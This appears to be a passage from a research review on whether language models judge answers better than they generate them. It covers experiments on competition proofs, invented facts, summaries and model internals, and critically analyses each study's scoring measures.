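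The proof works for any task with right and wrong answers, however easy. A model trained this way might perfectly rank attempts at writing the alphabet backwards and still be unable to write it backwards itself. So the experiment is good evidence that a network can learn to check round trips, at least when it has a right one and a wrong one to compare. But it is weak evidence that the difficulty of the search stopped the network from generating them, because nobody trained it to generate them. A fairer comparison would train one copy of the model to find trips and another to check them.

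### Steps in competition proofs

*Hard2Verify* compares generating and checking in models that reason at length. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to problems from recent mathematics competitions, most of them proofs. Experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and found 58% correct, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. Each model then judged its own steps. On all but a few problems, it judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly.

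It is easier to get this result than it looks. A model that accepts every step judges exactly as many steps correctly as it got right, so it takes no skill to draw level. The difference between the two shares is

(wrong steps rejected − right steps rejected) / all steps.

If a model gets six of ten steps right, then catches three of its four mistakes and rejects one correct step, it has judged eight steps correctly. The gap between its checking and generating accuracy is 20 points. Any model that rejects more wrong steps than correct ones will have a positive gap.

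Balanced accuracy is a better test of skill. On the steps from all three models, GPT-5 scored 87%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 71%. Weaker models accepted nearly every step, so GPT-4.1 scored 56% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 54%.

The best checkers were roughly the models that are best at solving hard problems, and the paper suggests that checking a proof may require some ability to solve the problem. However, o3-mini's results on REFUTE suggest that this ability isn't enough to find errors. Checking a Sudoku grid doesn't require it at all, since a few lines of code can check a grid without being able to solve one. Informal proofs are different because they are incomplete certificates. They leave out steps that the author considers obvious, and the checker has to work out whether they are. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one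 input. The open model Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong checker, accepted the step. The Lean kernel would have rejected a formal proof at that point because it doesn't fill gaps.

Longer reasoning helped a lot. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 61 at low reasoning effort and 75 at high effort on a measure that penalizes lopsided verdicts. Taking a majority vote of up to 16 quick judgments from the smaller gpt-oss model barely helped, perhaps because each judgment left out the same work.

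Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more errors in its own solutions than in the other models'. GPT-5 also missed the most errors in Gemini's solutions, so the reason may be that Gemini's errors were subtler, rather than that Gemini has a blind spot for its own mistakes.

### Rejecting an answer and then using it

In all these experiments, someone asked for a verdict, and the procedure then made use of it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, looked at what happens when nobody asks. They measured three things separately on the same problems:

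- *Generation*: how often a model solves the problem alone.
- *Checking*: how often it correctly judges a proposed answer.
- *Use*: how often it gives a proposed answer as its own when a user or a software tool supplies one.

Some of the problems were logical formulas in which each clause has three alternatives. The researchers proposed settings of the variables that broke at least one clause. They asked twelve open models to judge these settings and let them write out their working. Eleven rejected at least 90% of the settings, and Llama 3.1 8B rejected 73%. But when the researchers offered the same settings as suggestions, the models nearly always adopted them. Qwen3-32B, for example, adopted essentially all of them, although it had rejected essentially all of them when asked to judge. Each model adopted between 93% and 100% of the settings it had rejected.

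Each judgment and each answer came from a separate query, so a model that adopted a setting it had rejected had no record of rejecting it. It probably didn't check the setting before answering. Most of these formulas had several valid settings, so a model could have offered a different one, but the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models never did.

*Checking competence* is how often a model's verdicts are correct when someone asks for them. Use is whether a check influences the model's answer. A model can be good at checking and still not use its checks, just as a diner who is good at arithmetic can overpay by not checking the bill.

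There is some doubt about how competent these checkers were. Kawada and Kellis gave the models that could write out their working only invalid settings to judge, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. GPT-4's record on map colouring shows that this can happen. When the models had to judge a whole setting in one word, and some of the settings were valid, ten of the twelve did no better than chance. But a separate test that went clause by clause gave balanced accuracies between 67% and 100% for eleven of them, so most had real skill when they took the problem in small pieces. (The models in the 2022 critique experiments had the opposite trouble, and could tell that a setting was wrong more reliably than they could name the broken clause.)

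Further experiments used arithmetic to study the models' internals. If a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 138, the last digit shows that this is wrong, since 4 × 8 + 5 ends in 7. If it reports 137, the last digit is correct, and you have to redo the sum to find the error. Kawada and Kellis call the last-digit test a certificate, but it can never confirm an answer, so a wrong last digit is better called a refuting witness.

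The researchers could tell from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B whether a proposed number passed the last-digit test with 84% accuracy, and from that of the small Gemma 4 model, E4B, with 75% accuracy. They then artificially strengthened or weakened the pattern of activity that carried this information. This moved Gemma's rate of accepting proposed answers from 37% to 53% but hardly changed Llama's. So Llama's internal activity contained the relevant information, perhaps more clearly than Gemma's did, but that information had almost no effect on its answers.

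Reasoning before answering may make models somewhat less likely to adopt wrong suggestions. In tests on physics and molecular biology, the models could write up to 4,096 tokens of working before they answered, but ten of the twelve typically wrote 33 or fewer. Gemma 4 31B was one of the two that typically wrote more. On circuits and gene sequences, it adopted 93% of the wrong suggestions when it had to answer at once, 45% when it wrote short working, and 21% when it wrote long working. The longer working may have caused the improvement, or Gemma may have written more on problems where it was already less likely to adopt the suggestion.

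All twelve models have at most 70 billion parameters, so these results may not carry over to the strongest current ones. Anyone building a system around a model can also easily work around the problem by asking the model for a verdict first and discarding whatever it rejects, as Song and colleagues' filter does. This helps only if the verdicts are good, and the small models gave poor verdicts on Sudoku.

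### What a transformer can check in one pass

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, argue that checking should be easier than generating for language models because of how the models are built. Nearly all such models are *transformers*, networks that process a text in a fixed number of layers. The researchers treat reasoning as finding a route through a graph, where each point is a conclusion and each arrow is a valid inference. A proof is a route from the premises to the final conclusion.

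To check a proposed route, a network must confirm that an arrow leads from each point to the next. It can look up every arrow at once and then test whether all the lookups succeeded, so the number of layers it needs doesn't grow with the length of the route. Checking a route is in *TC⁰*, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates can take majority votes. Transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision have about the same power as these circuits.

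Finding a route seems to require more depth, because whether an arrow is worth following depends on where later arrows lead. Deciding whether any route exists is complete for the class NL, which most theorists believe is larger than TC⁰. So unless NL equals TC⁰, no transformer of fixed depth can find routes in every graph in a single pass. If some conclusions need several premises at once, the problem becomes as hard as any in P.

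This is a better argument than a bare appeal to P ≠ NP because it is about the networks themselves. It also describes a different gap, since an ordinary program can find a route quickly by marking the points one arrow away from the start, then the points two arrows away, and so on. Finding a route is hard only when it has to be done all at once. A model that writes out its reasoning can mark the points in the same way, so the argument doesn't apply to it. It does apply to a model that has to write down the route immediately, because choosing the first arrow requires knowing which way leads to the goal.

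The theorem also guarantees only that some transformer can do the check, not that training will produce that transformer. Checking a map colouring is in TC⁰ too, because a network can likewise test every border at once, but GPT-4's verdicts on colourings were no better than guesses.

Feng and colleagues' measurements also suggest that training is important. They had three small models from different companies choose among one another's answers to mathematics problems. For most of the generators, the best checker was one of the other two models. They report that *When Does Verification Pay Off?* likewise found that a model gains less from a checker that resembles it. All three models are transformers, so their architecture can't explain why one would judge another's work better than its own.

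The most important assumption is that checking an inference is a lookup, as it is in a graph, where an arrow is either present or absent. In the competition proofs, the hard part was deciding whether a single step followed from the one before it. A model that can't tell which steps follow gains nothing from being able to check them all at once.

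## Measured gaps on tasks without short certificates

Trivia answers and summaries don't come with short certificates. If such certificates were the only thing that made checking easy, language models would be no better at judging these outputs than at producing them, so a gap would refute that view. What a gap means for a weaker view, which allows for other causes, depends on what caused the gap.

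Davidson and colleagues distinguish gaps by their cause. A *computational* gap comes from searching, as in Sudoku. A *factual* gap arises because picking a name from a list is easier than remembering it. An *aesthetic* gap lets people admire Shakespeare without being able to write like him. Factual gaps are the easiest to study, because the answers are clearly right or wrong and researchers can trace them to particular sentences in the training data.

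Summaries don't fit neatly into this scheme. Which of two summaries reads better is an aesthetic question, but whether a summary is faithful usually has a right answer. Finding that answer doesn't require searching through trillions of candidates or having a good memory, since the checker has the source.

### Facts that models recognise but can't recall

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts so they could control how often a model saw each one. One was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten rewordings of each fact. During training, they asked each model to answer questions about the facts and, separately, to judge proposed answers. The training text contained only statements, so the models had no practice at either task with these facts.

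All eight models learned to judge the answers before they could recall them. For a while, a model could be well above chance at judging and close to zero at recalling. The gap usually closed with more training, though it never closed for the smaller Phi-4 model. Developers could easily miss the gap, because the training loss (how badly a model predicts its training text) can fall steadily while the gap opens and closes.

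The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, but recognition declined more slowly and then levelled off. Recognition stayed higher in larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts.

A third experiment replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. The models switched to giving the new answer, but accepted both answers when asked to judge them. No training sentence had stated that the old answer was wrong, and real updates often leave this out too.

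The models in these experiments may have recognized familiar pairs of names rather than facts. Some control questions paired an invented cure with a real disease, such as malaria, and a model could get those right by accepting only names that had appeared together in its training data. This would also explain why the models accepted both the old answer and the new one. For some facts, accepting both can be correct, since a disease can have two cures.

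Still, judging a proposed answer was easier than supplying one, even though neither a certificate nor a search was involved. This refutes the strong version of the certificate view.

### Stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Outside researchers can't control what commercial models train on, so Davidson and colleagues tested the models on facts that the web covers to different degrees. They used closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, NBA basketball scores, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. They made false statements by changing an index value by 2%, a score by up to ten points, or two of the lottery numbers.

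The results resembled those for the invented facts. With very little coverage, the models could neither recall facts nor judge whether stated ones were true. With more coverage, they could judge but often not recall, and with the most they could do both. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled 50% of the scores, accepted 80% of the true scores it was shown and rejected 88% of the false ones.

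The averages over all three datasets are weaker evidence than they look. Guessing gets half of the judgments right but almost never produces the right index value. Suppose a model can recall a share *k* of the answers, and tosses a coin when it has to judge any of the others. It will judge

*k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = (1 + *k*)/2

of the statements correctly, although it can't recognise a single fact that it can't recall. Here is how that formula compares with the measured results, in percent:

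| Model | Recalled | Judged correctly | Expected from recall and coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 83 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 82 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 67 | 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 73 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30 | 63 | 65 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0 | 39 | 50 |

Five of the six models scored within two points of the formula's prediction, and GPT-5.4 nano did worse than chance. The averages therefore give no evidence that the models recognised facts they couldn't recall. The basketball scores from around 2013 do give such evidence, because the formula predicts 75% for a model that recalls half of them, and GPT-5.4 judged 84% correctly. It must have fallen short of the formula elsewhere, perhaps on the lottery, where GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same 40% of the false statements. Some models also refused to answer certain recall questions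 but never refused to judge, so their recall may be better than their scores suggest.

Extra reasoning made almost no difference to recall. When GPT-5.4's reasoning effort was raised from low to medium, the share of true statements it accepted rose from 82% to 90%, but the share of false ones it rejected fell from 64% to 61%. More thinking time lets someone try more ways of filling in a Sudoku, but it doesn't help them remember a score they never learned. This is a good reason to keep factual gaps separate from computational ones.

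The researchers also looked for outdated answers in commercial models, using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. The models were less likely to reject a false claim about a chart position if the song had held that position in a nearby week than if it was a random song from the top ten. The effect was strongest one week away and faded by five. Davidson and colleagues interpret this as old answers remaining after an update. But Gemini 3 Flash made about as many mistakes with later weeks as with earlier ones, which looks more like imprecise recall of dates. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with earlier weeks, which fits their interpretation better.

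### Why filtering didn't help with trivia

Song and colleagues explained the near-zero gain from filtering trivia answers by suggesting that a model has either learned a fact or hasn't. The experiments with invented facts show a stage in between.

Davidson and colleagues think the trivia facts were past that stage because the training text had covered them well enough for recall to catch up with recognition. This can't be true of all the facts, since the largest Qwen-2 model answered only 41% of the questions correctly. But the explanation would still work if most facts were either very well covered or hardly covered at all. To test this, one could sort the questions by how often their facts appear in the training text and see whether filtering helps with those in the middle.

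The two studies also used different measures. Suppose a model always names Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia, but rejects Sydney and accepts Canberra when asked to judge them. The gap is then as large as possible by the accuracy measure, but filtering the model's answers gains nothing because none of them is right. A model that has just begun to recognise a fact is likely to behave this way.

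A model's own wrong answers may also be harder for it to reject than ones researchers make up, because they are the ones it rates most plausible. So a model could show a large gap in one study and none in the other, and both studies could be right.

### Learning which summaries people prefer

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) looked for a gap in summarization by comparing two ways of training a model to summarize online posts. Both start with the same model and the same pairs of summaries, with the one people preferred marked in each pair.

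*Offline* training adjusts the writer directly, making the preferred summaries more probable relative to the rejected ones. *Online* training first uses the pairs to train a *reward model*, which scores summaries. The writer then produces 25 new summaries of each post and trains on those the reward model scores highest and lowest.

Online training's advantage is surprising because the reward model learned people's preferences from the same pairs. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same result under ideal conditions, including perfect training and a reward model that can represent exactly the same preferences as the writer. In practice, the win rate, or how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary, was 10 to 12 points higher with online training. The difference stayed about the same when they used smaller and smaller parts of the data.

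Their explanation is that learning to recognise a good summary is easier than learning to write one. They compare this to a maze, where judging a route only requires learning that a good one reaches the exit without going through walls, while walking the maze requires learning which way to turn at every junction. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler rules, a limited set of preferences may be enough to train a model to judge summaries well but not to write them well. The judging model then narrows the search to writing models that do well by some simple standard.

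The results with reward models also fit this account. At choosing the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the model that wrote them did about as well as one of the same size, and a larger one brought no clear improvement. This suggests that the rule for picking summaries is fairly simple, though noisy preference data could also have limited all the reward models to similar performance.

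The account also predicts that online training should lose its advantage when judging is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, which makes writing simpler. The advantage fell to about one point.
- They replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. Judging by this standard requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can just copy it. Online training brought no improvement, although another round of offline training still helped a little.

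Neither test is conclusive. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the two-word summaries that the models trained on, and there may be less room to improve a summary that short. In the other test, the reward model may have judged poorly because it had no access to the reference. Poor judgments wouldn't help the writer even if judging is generally easier than writing.

In another part of the evidence, Swamy and colleagues found that a separate reward model ranked new pairs of summaries more accurately than a score computed from the writing model's own word probabilities. They took this as a sign that the second kind of judge was harder to train because training it amounted to learning to write. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* offers a rival explanation, that a score based on word probabilities depends too much on exact wording. Training that raises the score of "the bridge is closed"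 may leave the score of "the crossing is shut" unchanged or even lower it.

In experiments with six language models, the separate reward models usually did better than scores based on word probabilities when answers had been paraphrased or translated. But on mathematics and code, the scores based on word probabilities did as well or better, which is hard to explain if the difference comes from the difficulty of generating answers. Sensitivity to wording might also explain the result for two-word summaries, since two words leave little room for paraphrase.

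Whichever explanation is right, the 10 to 12 points are evidence that judging a summary can be easier than writing one even without a certificate. Faithfulness and adequacy could still be hard to certify. The reward models learned which summaries people liked, and people could easily like a fluent summary with an invented detail. Picking the best of 25 summaries is also easier than ruling out errors in any one of them.

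### When models generate better than they judge

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argued for almost the opposite gap. They noticed that GPT-4 could write an impressive story and then fail to answer a simple question about it. They proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to do the same.

The paradox holds for a task if a person who generates as well as the model would judge much better than the model does. A model that judges better than it generates can still fit the paradox, as long as the difference is larger in people.

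On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than people at writing answers but worse at picking the right answer from a list. When choosing between news summaries, GPT-4 picked the right one every time if the others were off topic, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong. People did well in both cases.

The writing test was easier because a writer can avoid details it is unsure about, while a judge is tested on whatever mistakes the designers put in. So these results don't show that GPT-4 was worse at judging its own summaries than at writing them. A separate test came closer to measuring this by having GPT-4 write texts and then answer questions about them. GPT-4 made frequent mistakes in its answers, and people answered the same questions more accurately.

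In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to judge whether given examples fitted a concept, and write examples of their own. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that didn't fit it, and then correctly judged that the line didn't rhyme.

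The models judged about 27.5% of the examples wrongly and wrote bad examples 40% of the time. The paper reports failure rates of 0.55 for judging and 0.40 for writing because the researchers doubled the error rate for judging, so that guessing would score 1. Doubling makes it easier to compare the models' judgments with guessing, but it also makes judging look harder than writing. Neither the doubled rate nor the original shows whether judging is easier than writing, since the models could choose what example to write but not what to judge.

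Scoring rules also affect a result from Chandak and colleagues. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems, models were about as good at judging answers as at producing them, and the smaller models were worse at judging. When judging, a model saw one option at a time and got credit for a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the wrong ones. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a model that judges each option correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get credit for only about 60% of the questions (0.95¹⁰).

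An answer key made judging much easier. When DeepSeek-V3 graded another model's answers to the MATH problems without a key, its agreement with the true grades was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With the key, its agreement rose to 0.98, and a model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to solve problems didn't become correspondingly better at judging their own solutions. But training models only to judge their solutions made them about as good at solving the problems as models trained to solve them, and they used less reasoning. Training a model to judge may also train it to solve, because judging a solution often involves working out the answer.

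### Writing and checking faithful summaries

There is very little direct evidence on whether a model is better at writing faithful summaries or detecting unfaithful ones. The closest comparison is in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, which uses 750 summaries from FaithBench. GPT-4o is one of the ten models that wrote the summaries and also one of the judges.

Annotators found an unwanted error in 396 of the FaithBench summaries, or 53%. GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of at most 66% when it judged summaries without help from annotations. These figures don't show whether writing or checking a summary is easier, because the 53% covers all ten writers and FaithBench is deliberately hard for automatic detectors. On another dataset, RAGTruth, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was as high as 85%.

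Even with ideal data, the accuracy and filtering measures could give opposite results. Suppose that a model writes faithful summaries 90% of the time, and correctly judges 85% of the faithful ones and 85% of the unfaithful ones. Its judging accuracy is five percentage points lower than its writing accuracy. But if it writes 1,000 summaries and discards those it judges unfaithful, it keeps 765 of the 900 faithful ones and 15 of the 100 unfaithful ones. About 98% of the remaining summaries are faithful, up from 90%.

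This assumes that a model can spot its own errors as easily as another model's. The paper tests on a small scale whether models judge their own responses leniently. Two other judges each found the fewest errors in Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses, while Gemini ranked its own responses second, finding 31 errors in them and 29 in o3-mini's. Gemini therefore showed no obvious favouritism, though it could still have missed errors that the other judges would have caught.

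Small models such as FaithLens can learn to judge faithfulness well. Si and colleagues trained FaithLens first on carefully selected examples and then with rewards for correct verdicts and good explanations. This result bears more directly on faithfulness than the preference experiments do. But showing that judging is easier to learn than writing would also require training the same small model to write faithful summaries.

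### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict gaps in different places:

| Explanation | Where checking should have an advantage | A result that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Answers that come with short, complete evidence | Models recognised invented facts before they could recall them |
| Recognition and recall | Facts that a model has only partly learned | A large model gained 17 points by filtering its Sudoku answers |
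| Ease of learning | Tasks where a good answer is simpler to recognise than to produce | A 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing on Sudoku, whose rules are very simple |
| Output length | Tasks with long answers but one-word verdicts | Online training had no advantage on full-length summaries scored by ROUGE-L |
| Familiarity | Tasks that the training text often shows people checking | Models could judge invented facts without having seen anyone check them |

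Output length is the simplest of these. If a model gets each token right 99% of the time and a single mistake spoils the answer, it will get a 50-token answer right only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), while a verdict takes one token. Davidson and colleagues mention length as a likely contributor to factual gaps. Length matters most when only one answer is correct, as with a row of lottery numbers. A summary can be worded in many ways, so an unexpected word usually does no harm.

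The results with two-word summaries can't separate the effect of output length from that of ease of learning, because shorter answers are also easier to learn to write. The ROUGE-L experiment is more informative because its summaries were long and the advantage still disappeared.

The models in the experiments with invented facts had never seen anyone check those facts, so familiarity with the check can't explain why they learned to judge first. But they had seen the names together, and familiarity with the answer may account for much of recognition. That would explain why old answers persisted after an update, and it would make a model a poor judge of a false claim that people often repeat.

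The Sudoku result may fit badly with the ease-of-learning theory simply because the 7-billion-parameter model had no special training on Sudoku. It may not have learned the rules, even if they are easy to learn. The theory is about how many examples a model needs, so a test of it has to control the training data, as Davidson and colleagues did for facts.

A similar experiment could compare several of the explanations at once. One group of questions would give a list of 40 numbers and ask for five that add up to a target. Another would ask for the five numbers that were paired with an invented name in the training text. The answers would be equally long, and the researchers could give a model the same amount of practice at producing and judging both kinds. If output length explains the gap between generating and checking, the gap should be about the same size for both groups. If recognition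 explains it, the gap for the invented names should open early in training and then close. The certificate view predicts that the gap for the sums will remain, because even a model that has fully learned to add still has to search for the right five numbers.
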